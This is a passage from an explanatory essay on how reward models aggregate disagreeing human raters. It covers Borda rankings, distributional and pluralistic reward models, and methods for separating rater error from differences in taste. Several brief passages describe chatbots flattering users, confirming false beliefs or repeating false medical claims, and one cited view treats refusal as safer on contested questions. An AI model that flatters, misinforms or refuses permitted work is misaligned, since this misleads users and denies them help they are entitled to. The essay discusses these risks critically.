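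With hidden context, a reward model fitted in the usual way provably ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, so the scores and the Borda counts put the replies in the same order.

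Suppose that ten raters rank three replies:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | A | B | C |
| Four | B | C | A |

A beats each of the others by six votes to four, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, which gives it 0.7. C gets 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks B first. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices, B scores about 0.3 more than A. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

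Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 more than B. No rater prefers C to B, but including C changes which of A and B comes first. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that language models easily produce many versions of the same answer, so a ranking can depend on how many paraphrases happen to be in the data. If a developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the result instead ranks replies by how many rivals each one beats, which puts A first.

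An advantage of Borda's rule is that it rewards replies that most people find acceptable. Four raters like A least, while nobody ranks B last. But the rule can reward blandness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three equally large groups who choose between summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values of the long and short summaries, and the third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary is worth 1 on average, compared with 1.33 for each of the others. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary still wins 50.3% of its contests with each rival, so it has the highest Borda count.

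Shirali and colleagues tested how often a Borda ranking depends on how frequently each answer appears in the comparisons. They estimated how much different political groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 survey questions. Changing the frequencies could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136 of those.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the rule may also have a reason to lie. If the six raters who prefer A falsely claim to like C better than B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins.

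### Learning a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a spread, which should show how a reply's score varies with the hidden context. They tried two versions:

- **Mean and variance.** The model gives each reply a bell curve, with a centre μ and a width σ. The probability that a rater prefers A is Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
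- **Categorical.** The model has a fixed list of possible scores and gives each reply a probability for every score on the list. The probability that a rater prefers A is the chance that a score drawn for A beats one drawn for B, with a tie counting as half.

A bell curve has only one peak, but the categorical version can represent a reply that half the raters love and half hate.

They tested both models on a dataset of chatbot replies from the company Anthropic. In half the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half the less harmful one. The models weren't given information about which criterion the raters had used. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from the spread within each reply. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was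 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the combined data indicated hidden context in both cases.

The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful replies. For each prompt they compared a harmful reply with a safe one. They tried choosing replies by a low point in the spread, below which only 1% of the scores fall, so that a reply with some very bad scores would lose. The results for models trained on the combined data were:

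| Model | How often the harmful reply won | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The spread didn't help by itself. Both distributional models preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did until the researchers used the cautious rule.

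This experiment also isn't about taste, because a rater who chose the more helpful reply and a rater who chose the less harmful one answered different questions and so didn't contradict each other. The experiment shows that a distributional model can detect when a developer has mixed two questions together. In a talk called *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the method's co-authors described such detection as the method's main use. A wide spread is a sign that developers should look at their data more carefully.

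### Newer distributional models

Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on every rater's choice and tested whether the models could tell pairs the raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. The models' ROC AUC was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. This result is more relevant to taste, because the raters answered the same question about the same replies.

Comparisons alone can't determine how wide the curves are in the mean-and-variance model, because doubling every centre and every width leaves all the predicted choices the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this problem by adding two yes-or-no labels to each reply, one for whether it reaches a low threshold and one for whether it reaches a high threshold. If a reply has an 84% chance of reaching the low threshold and a 50% chance of reaching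 the high one, the bell curve's centre must be at the high threshold, and its width must equal the distance between the two.

They trained models on four datasets with split votes. After training on one of them, MultiPref, the new models picked the better reply 78% to 82% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72% for an ordinary model and 73% for a mean-and-variance model without thresholds. On another test, though, one version of the new model scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

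It is less clear that the new spreads match the raters' disagreements. Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from the scores of an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge, not from people. One judge's scores contain no disagreement between people. When they used their models to improve a chatbot, they measured its success with another single-score reward model. So their results are good evidence of better rankings, but weaker evidence that a wide curve means people disagree.

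In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several complete reward functions and give each a weight, rather than giving each reply its own spread. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of replies A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of raters who do. For our 60–40 split, a function that prefers A could have a weight of 0.6 and one that prefers B a weight of 0.4.

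They build the set one function at a time, training each new function on the errors left by the earlier ones. On each of four datasets they trained eight functions, and two to four were often enough to beat any single function that always picks a winner. The improvement levelled off at about six. That is a rather weak baseline, because a function that always picks a winner treats a 60/40 split as 100/0, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of several such models, so an ordinary model can't get every split right.

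Other designs allow spreads of almost any shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learns a probability for each level of quality, and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case with one fixed shape. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a model that produced several separate peaks for one reply, while one other reward model gave a single point and another gave a single narrow peak. This is only one example, and peaks in a model's output don't prove that real raters cluster in the same places.

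### How strong are the preferences?

A vote of six to four records how many people prefer each option, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some of the others may never learn how they could afford college.

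Suppose that six of our ten raters value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 10. B then has the higher mean value (4, against 0.6 for A), but A has the higher median (1, against 0 for B).

We can't infer the 10 from the comparisons alone. If the four raters valued B at only 1, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the means from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who sometimes choose inconsistently, and show that the usual statistical methods also can't recover how much people's preferences vary.

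A distributional model doesn't get around this. Even if the categorical model learned the true spreads, it would predict the wrong split, because it draws the scores for A and B separately, as if different people had given them. A's score is 1 with probability 0.6, and B's is 0 with probability 0.6, so A wins outright with probability 0.36. Both scores are 0 with probability 0.24, and the model counts half of those ties for A. It would therefore predict that 48% of raters prefer A, not 60%. To match the data, it has to learn different spreads. Halpern and Procaccia's functions avoid this particular problem because each one scores both replies.

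Better data could reveal more about the strength of raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who values A one point more than B picks A 73% of the time, while a rater with a gap of ten points picks A almost every time. If we knew how consistently each rater chose, we could estimate their gap. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated comparisons per person this would take. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses how long people take to choose as a clue to how strongly they feel.

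A developer who uses these methods to add up strengths of preference across people still needs a reason to treat one person's ten points as equal to another's. No amount of data about choices can justify that comparison. Consistency and speed measure how clear a preference is, which may differ from how much is at stake. For example, someone might quickly choose bullet points over paragraphs every time and hardly care, while another person might hesitate over two replies about a parent's illness because both matter to her a great deal.

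### Two readings of one spread

Suppose a model's spread of scores for a joke has two peaks, one near 1 and the other near 5. Someone who accepts the error view can read the spread as uncertainty about the joke's one correct score, which might be 1 or 5. Someone who thinks the disagreement is faultless can read it as a description of a population in which the joke deserves a 1 by some people's standards and a 5 by other people's. On that reading, no further fact about the joke would settle which score is right.

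Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their spreads don't represent a shortage of data, and that a spread can remain however much data the developer collects. This rules out only one kind of uncertainty, because hidden context includes lapses of judgement and misread instructions as well as differences in taste. A wide spread could therefore come from ten people with different senses of humour, or from ten people with the same sense of humour who are often distracted.

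The training method sometimes favours one interpretation of a model's spread of scores. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) trains a model to give each video a spread of scores, but the training data contain only one combined label per video, and the method pulls the spread towards that label. The remaining spread is very unlikely to show how viewers differed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates scores together with each worker's reliability, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for categories. It reviews an earlier model that in effect mixes a set of scores with the same scores reversed. The reversed scores would fit both a rater whose taste was the exact opposite of the majority's and one who had misread "choose the better reply" as "choose the worse".

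A developer who wants to know what a spread represents can collect more informative data:

| Extra data | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| More raters for the same pair | A shortage of data from a lasting split |
| The same rater judging the same pair twice | Wavering from firm views |
| Each rater's choices across many pairs | Scattered slips from a steady standard |
| Rankings of three or more replies | Different populations that produce the same pairwise votes |

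The second row relies on repeated labels, which Gordon and colleagues used to estimate slips. In our 60/40 split, 36% of raters will choose A both times if everybody wavers (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60% if everybody has a firm view. Shirali and colleagues similarly use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much preferences vary. The developer needs to know only that both choices came from one person, not who that person is.

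Rankings matter because populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise votes. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the more general result that researchers need rankings of at least three replies to identify the different types of rater.

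With these data, a developer could show that her raters belong to two groups with stable, opposed preferences. That would be evidence against random noise as the source of their disagreement, but not against a shared misunderstanding.

### Which reply should the chatbot give?

Even a perfect description of the raters doesn't choose a reply. Suppose that a third reply, C, is a compromise between A and B. The six raters value it at 0.5 and the four value it at 4. Three simple rules then pick three different replies:

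| | A | B | C | Rule that picks the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | **4** | 1.9 | Maximise average value |
| Median | **1** | 0 | 0.5 | Please the middle rater |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | Protect the worst-off |

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, grew out of such problems. Condorcet, whose jury theorem supports majority voting, also found that majority preferences can form a cycle. If one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever reply the chatbot gives, most raters would have preferred another one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for group decisions, even if its designers never chose one. It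 also notes that the comparison with elections is limited, because voters choose from a short list of candidates, while a chatbot can give an enormous number of replies.

Shirali and colleagues argue for picking the reply with the highest mean value. We can infer only the gaps between raters' values from their choices, so adding a constant to all of one person's values shouldn't change which reply a rule picks. Protecting the worst-off, by picking the reply whose lowest value is highest, fails this test. If we add 20 to all of the four raters' values, they make the same choices, but the lowest values become 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, so the rule picks A instead of C. B still has the highest mean, since every reply's mean rises by eight.

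This is a strong objection to applying the worst-off rule to scores that come only from choices. It is weaker if we can measure from a meaningful zero, such as the point at which a reply harms the user. The mean has a similar weakness. If we divide the four raters' original values by 20, they still prefer the same replies, but A has the highest mean. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone wavers according to the same formula, which fixes the size of a point. They also accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

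In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) take average value as the goal and ask how far each training method can fall short of it. In the simplest setting, the worst-case shortfall of ordinary reward-model training is about twice that of Nash learning, which trains a chatbot to win pairwise comparisons without first giving each reply a score. When training also limits how far the chatbot may change, the worst case for ordinary methods can be far larger or even unlimited. These results should worry a developer who wants to maximise average value, but they matter less to one who prefers the median and doesn't think strengths of preference can be added up.

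*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* sets a weaker standard. It rules out any policy if another policy would be better for one group and no worse for any other. In our example, A, B and C all meet this standard, because switching from any one of them to another makes somebody worse off.

How we should judge the cautious rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested also depends on what the spread represents. Suppose a risky reply has a mean of 2 and a width of 1.5, and a safe one has a mean of 1 and a width of 0.5. The lowest 1% of scores fall below about −1.5 for the risky reply and −0.2 for the safe one, so the rule picks the safe reply. If the spread represents uncertainty about one correct score, the developer is being careful, but if it represents a population of raters, she is letting the unhappiest 1% decide. That may be right for a reply that could injure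 someone, but a joke that amuses 99 people out of 100 could lose to one that mildly amuses everybody.

### More than one voice

Some researchers want to avoid picking a single winner. Their proposals come under the name pluralistic alignment. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways of using their set of reward functions, each of which produces its own version of the chatbot:

- The system asks every version and shows the user the range of replies, or combines them into one.
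- The system picks the version that fits a preference the user has stated.
- The system picks a version at random, in proportion to its weight, so that about 60% of users get a reply in the style of A and 40% get one in the style of B.

Random choice suits requests for jokes or stories, where many users may welcome variety, but it is hard to defend where the error view is right. If 40% of raters believe a false claim about a medicine, a chatbot that reproduces this split will repeat the claim to 40% of the people who ask. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the related worry that copying a population's opinions may amplify its prejudices. Halpern and colleagues accept that their method may be inappropriate for highly contested or sensitive questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

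*Position* (2026) objects more broadly. It supports the criticism of training on a single target, but argues that developers should first set a floor of objective requirements, even though this excludes many preferences people really have. It also discusses a contractualist alternative by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences and want the people affected to negotiate standards for each use of AI. Both proposals move the decision away from the reward model. A relativist about taste could accept either, but someone who thinks moral disagreements can also be faultless will ask whose standard sets the floor.

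Personalisation seems the obvious answer when disagreement is faultless. The six raters who prefer A get it and the four who prefer B get that, so each person receives the reply they value most. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reward model to each user because a model that averages over a population serves some groups poorly. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, one for each subpopulation, and lets their weights depend on the prompt. A group's preferences could then count for more in requests about humour than in requests about code.

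But a personalised model, like jury learning's predictions, can treat a user's errors as taste. If a user keeps preferring replies that flatter her or confirm a false belief, the model will give her more of them. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward functions small partly because they fear that extreme personalisation would create echo chambers. Personalisation also can't help when one reply has to serve everyone, as when the four raters and the six are in the same group chat and someone asks the chatbot for a joke.

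## How can error be told from faultless disagreement in real ratings?

Developers who want to preserve differences in taste still need to separate them from raters' mistakes. To do that, they need evidence about why each rater gave a particular answer. Plank wrote in 2022 that the field still lacked a theory of what makes a label an error rather than a response to a hard case. Relativists about taste have part of an answer, because even they think a rater can be wrong about a joke by her own standard.

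### Mistakes that a relativist can accept

A relativist can accept at least five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | She clicks "yes" without reading the joke | Reading it |
| Misreading | He thinks the question asks whether most people would laugh | A clearer question |
| Not knowing the item | She doesn't recognise the song that the joke parodies | Hearing the song |
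| Misapplying one's own standard | He loves puns but rejects a good one because he has just read fifty others | Rating it on another day |
| False factual belief | She thinks the joke mocks a real accident victim, but the victim is fictional | Learning this |

None of these corrections requires the rater to adopt anyone else's sense of humour. Roughly, then, a label is faulty if the rater would withdraw it after reading everything properly and learning the relevant facts, without changing her standard of taste. She may not be to blame for a faulty label, since whoever wrote the question may have caused the misreading by wording it vaguely.

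The condition that her standard stayed the same is the hardest to check. If she laughs after hearing the song, she has probably understood the joke for the first time. But an hour of listening to similar songs might also have changed what she finds funny.

### Would raters give the same answer twice?

Suppose a dataset builder shows our ten raters the same joke again, after they have forgotten their first answers. If the original six-to-four split came from fixed standards and nobody made a mistake, all ten would repeat their answers. The split might instead have come from ten people who each say yes with probability 0.6. Each would then have a 36% chance of saying yes both times (0.6 × 0.6) and a 16% chance of saying no both times (0.4 × 0.4), for a 52% chance of repeating their first answer.

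The results are harder to interpret if people have fixed standards but sometimes slip. A rater who clicks the wrong button 10% of the time gives the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If all ten raters repeat their answers, we can practically rule out that they were all wavering, since wavering raters would all repeat their answers with a probability of only 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But the probability of exactly seven repeats is 14% if they were wavering and 17% if they had fixed standards and slipped 10% of the time. The builder would need more jokes or more raters to tell these two explanations apart.

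Real raters seem to fall between the extremes. In Gordon and colleagues' data on toxic comments, people repeated their own answers about 71% of the time when raters had split roughly six to four. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) describes a smaller test in which five people each rescored 60 images. A person's two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people's scores. People agreed with themselves more than with each other, but some of the difference between two raters would probably have appeared if one person had rated twice.

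Having the same person rate an item twice is a good way to find slips, but it can't find stable mistakes. For example, a rater who doesn't know the original song will miss a parody of it both times.

Raters may also change their answers without having made a mistake. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after practice at recognising techniques of social influence. If their answers change, they may have become better at the task. When people rate jokes twice, their taste may also have changed between ratings. A shorter gap reduces this problem but makes it easier for them to remember their first answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating the task may make raters careless or lead them to relax their standards when they are tired, which can cause new mistakes.

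### Questions with obvious answers

Builders can also catch inattentive raters with control items, which have answers that no reasonable person would dispute. Fleisig and colleagues recommend these to check quality without punishing disagreement. For jokes, the builder could ask which animal appears in the first line. Someone who clicks at random has about a 3% chance of getting all five of five yes-or-no controls right (0.5⁵).

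A control question can also test whether a rater understood a particular joke. If the joke depends on two meanings of "bank", the builder can ask what the word means in the last line. But it would be a mistake to use a very popular joke as a control and reject everyone who says it isn't funny, because that assumes nobody could reasonably dislike it, which is the point in dispute.

Fleisig and colleagues also mention checks on how long raters take and whether they give related labels to similar items. These checks are weaker evidence. A rater who answers in two seconds may not have read the joke, or she may have known at once whether she found it funny. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which people who run machine learning projects couldn't distinguish minority opinions from "noise" caused by raters ignoring the instructions. Control items help only if the builder keeps questions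 of fact separate from questions of taste.

### One peak or two?

The builder can look at how raters' scores are spread. Random slips around one answer should usually produce a single peak, while two groups with different standards might produce two.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this idea on pairs of sentences. They asked 50 people per pair to rate, on a slider, how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. Some people use the ends of a slider more readily than others, so the researchers rescaled each person's answers. After removing unusable data, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

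For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one a single bell curve and the other able to combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings, so that a chance cluster wouldn't count as a second group. Most pairs needed only one curve, but about 20% had a second curve that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings.

Two peaks in the ratings are good evidence against random slips around one answer, but they don't prove that raters have different tastes. In one of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's examples, people seemed to disagree about whether swatting something has to be forceful, but they may have understood the word differently. Two peaks for a joke could appear because half the raters judged whether they found it funny and half judged whether most readers would. A single peak doesn't show that tastes are the same, because people's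 senses of humour may differ gradually instead of falling into two groups.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagreed because they had too little information. They showed raters single words, sentences or paragraphs. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase, but random errors from tiredness shouldn't produce extra peaks. Using several curves also helped more for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

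Correcting mistakes may increase disagreement. Suppose two raters both say that a parody isn't funny because neither recognises the song. If the builder plays them the original song and only one then laughs at the parody, they disagree for the first time.

Data cleaning can also hide differences in taste. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's. This may be sensible when the task is to understand sentences, but if the task is to rate jokes, it could remove everyone with an unusual sense of humour. They also left out a collection of puns because the labels might be noisy, explaining in a footnote that some people "just don't appreciate puns". On a relativist's view, such people can label puns as unfunny without adding noise.

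### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater's reasons can reveal a mistake that she would make again. One rater may say a joke isn't funny because "it's only about a man who visits a bank", and another because she can't stand puns. The first rater has probably missed the other meaning of "bank", while the second seems to have understood the joke.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a procedure based on reasons. They also used pairs of sentences, which four raters labelled according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The procedure had two rounds:

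1. The raters labelled 500 pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give more than one label to a pair, and produced 1,933 explained labels in total.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. In one case, a text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. A rater wrote that this contradicted the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. When she judged the explanations later, she rejected her own, presumably because the text gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three raters accepted her explanation, but the label still counted as an error.

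This definition is close to what a relativist needs, because it relies on the rater's own later judgement rather than a vote. Raters stood by 89% of their explanations. The 500 pairs had received 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these were errors. Removing the rejected explanations raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters and several labels per item. A lot of disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair. The researchers had chosen these pairs because earlier raters disagreed about them, so ordinary data would probably contain less disagreement.

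They also tried keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three raters accepted. Agreement rose to 0.69, and the average number of labels per pair fell to 1.28. This stricter test may find mistakes that the original rater can't see. With jokes, though, it could also remove ratings that reflect legitimate tastes, since people who love puns might reject "it's just a pun" as a reason.

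Collecting judgements twice also helps distinguish inconsistency over time, where a rater rejects her own earlier explanation, from lasting disagreement, where two raters stand by opposite labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to estimate both how difficult each item is and how far raters differ in stable ways.

The procedure has limits. A rater who still hasn't noticed the second meaning of "bank" may approve her mistaken explanation. Reading other people's explanations may help her notice it, but may also persuade her to share their taste. If her only explanation is "it made me laugh", there is little to check.

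### Letting raters argue

If raters can question each other's reasons, they may find mistakes they wouldn't notice alone. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* with 316 workers from Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Others used a written definition to judge whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

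The workers first labelled ten texts alone. A program then put them into groups of three, with one dissenter in each, and they discussed the text in two rounds of written chat. Finally, each person privately chose one of the two original answers or said that the dispute was irresolvable. After some workers dropped out, the researchers had 308 groups of two or three people.

The correct answer was already known for 25 of the sentences about places, and workers gave significantly better answers to these after a discussion. Workers who only looked at the sentences again, or only learned that others disagreed, didn't improve significantly, but these two comparison groups had just 24 and 26 people. In groups that began with two people against one, the discussion was about as likely to end in agreement with the original majority as to end in any other way, so dissenters didn't simply give in.

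The discussions therefore corrected real mistakes in a task with right answers. Failures to agree are harder to interpret. Groups were less likely to agree if their members said that the dispute involved personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence. In the model that Schaekermann and colleagues fitted, the odds of agreement when everyone in a group gave taste as a reason were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have decided that the dispute was a matter of taste because they had failed to persuade anyone.

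The rate at which groups reached agreement did not differ significantly between the sarcasm task and the places task, though it was slightly higher for sarcasm. This is a good reason not to call a whole task "subjective" and treat all its disagreements as faultless.

To interpret an agreement, we need to know why people changed their minds. Some workers said that others had pointed out details they had overlooked, which suggests that their first answers were mistakes. But someone who accepts another person's definition of sarcasm may have changed her standard instead. Workers could also earn a small bonus if their whole group gave the expert's answer, so money may have encouraged some of them to agree. A rater who refuses to change her answer isn't necessarily right by her own standard, because she may just be stubborn.

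In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who disagree explain their criteria to each other, then write a guideline for resolving similar cases. If ten raters agree that weak puns count as unfunny, a later rater who ignores that rule has made a mistake. But their agreement doesn't show that someone who found weak puns funny before the rule was written was mistaken.

### Whose standard do the instructions ask for?

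Dataset builders can also give raters a rule from the start. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which ask for the rater's own view, from prescriptive instructions, which tell raters to apply one standard, such as a social media company's policy.

If the instructions are prescriptive, a rater who departs from them is at fault. Suppose a comedy website bans puns and tells its raters to reject them all. A rater who approves a pun has made a mistake, even if the pun is funny by her own standard. A relativist can agree, because the rater's task was to judge whether the joke follows the website's rules, not whether it is funny.

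Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
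| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the short definition didn't. Raters given the short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as raters who gave their personal views, which suggests they were also relying on their own opinions. So a builder can't assume that raters are applying a common standard just because the question mentions criteria.

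The high agreement in the third group shows that people can apply the same rules in much the same way, not that there is one correct view of what is hateful. Even long guidelines have gaps, which raters have to fill with their own judgement. If two raters disagree about a case the rules don't cover, the builder should improve the rules before blaming either of them.

Strict rules can also make raters agree on labels that hardly anyone would accept. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about researchers who classified violence on television. The researchers worked hard to achieve high agreement, but ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series. A rater could have applied their rules correctly and still produced a label that was useless to a parent choosing a programme.

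The opposite approach, asking raters for their own views, makes individual answers harder to check. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement may then come from real differences in belief or from mistakes. Asking what people "personally feel" may also remove the contradiction between their answers, as asking "Do you find this funny?" does.

Kraus and Kroll suggest treating disagreement according to the kind of task. If people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, a different count is probably an error. People identifying sexist language draw on their own experiences and beliefs, so the builder should expect legitimate differences. But Kraus and Kroll don't consider every answer to a subjective question equally valid, because people still get tired and misunderstand instructions. They recommend running a small pilot first and examining its disagreements.

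### Why do people prefer different AI replies?

A choice between two AI replies can combine several kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind the disagreements in their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, and then three of the researchers assigned causes to another 50 from each. The most common were:

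| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. This makes it hard to defend treating all disagreement as noise, but it doesn't show that most disagreements are faultless.

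Only some of these causes are plainly matters of taste. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". If two people prefer different versions of the verse, neither has necessarily made a mistake. But another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply, the chatbot described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Raters may have preferred different replies because they understood the request differently. People may also prefer a longer reply because they like detail, or because the shorter one leaves out something the user needs.

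"Errors" in the table means errors in the AI's replies, not errors by the raters. A rater who misses a false statement is mistaken about the reply, but two raters may both notice a small error and disagree about how much it matters. The researchers also had to judge the causes of disagreement from the examples, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

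Newer studies don't always separate error from taste. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to find arguments that people interpret differently. For example, raters may disagree about whether an argument for a multi-party system appeals to equality or to personal security. The study calls an argument subjective if even one rater gives a different answer from the others. Suppose four raters answer yes-or-no questions that each have one clear answer, and each rater makes a mistake 5% of the time. About 19% of the items would then count as subjective (1 − 0.95⁴), even if nobody's real opinion differed. The best model was fairly good at predicting which arguments raters would disagree about, with an F1 score of 0.80, but we can't tell from this score why they disagreed.

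A list of causes of disagreement is more useful if it separates kinds of fault from differences in opinion. Raumanns and colleagues describe such a list, by Sandri and colleagues, which separates sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information from subjectivity. One disagreement can still belong in several of these categories, and a developer may have to divide a single choice into parts.

### A false claim in a friendly tone

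Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his dog has just eaten grapes. Reply A is warm and reassuring, and says grapes are harmless to dogs. Reply B is curt, but correctly warns that grapes can poison dogs and tells him to call a vet. Six of our ten raters prefer A, and four prefer B.

The developer asks each rater two more questions, one about the facts and one about tone:

| Raters | Which reply is right about grapes? | Which tone do you prefer? | Which reply is better? |
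|---|---|---|---|
| Four | A | A | A |
| Two | B | A | A |
| Three | B | A | B |
| One | B | B | B |

The error view fits the question about grapes. Four raters have a false belief, and no standard of taste can make it true. Kölbel would call the claim non-discretionary, so he would agree that they are wrong. Repeated rating wouldn't expose the mistake, because they would probably choose A every time. Asking for their reasons might expose it, since a rater could write that grapes are only fruit and B is making a fuss.

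Relativism may fit the question about tone. Nine raters prefer the warm reply and one prefers the curt reply. If the nine say that the warm tone is better and the one says that it isn't, a relativist can hold that they contradict each other and are all correct. But answers about tone can still be wrong. For example, the one rater might have mistaken sincere sympathy for sarcasm.

The two raters who knew that A was wrong and still chose it are harder to classify. They agree with the three raters in the next row about the facts and the tone, but give tone more weight. Their choice may be correct if the developer asked which reply was more pleasant to read, but it is probably a mistake if she asked which would help the user more, because a soothing tone doesn't help the user save a poisoned dog.

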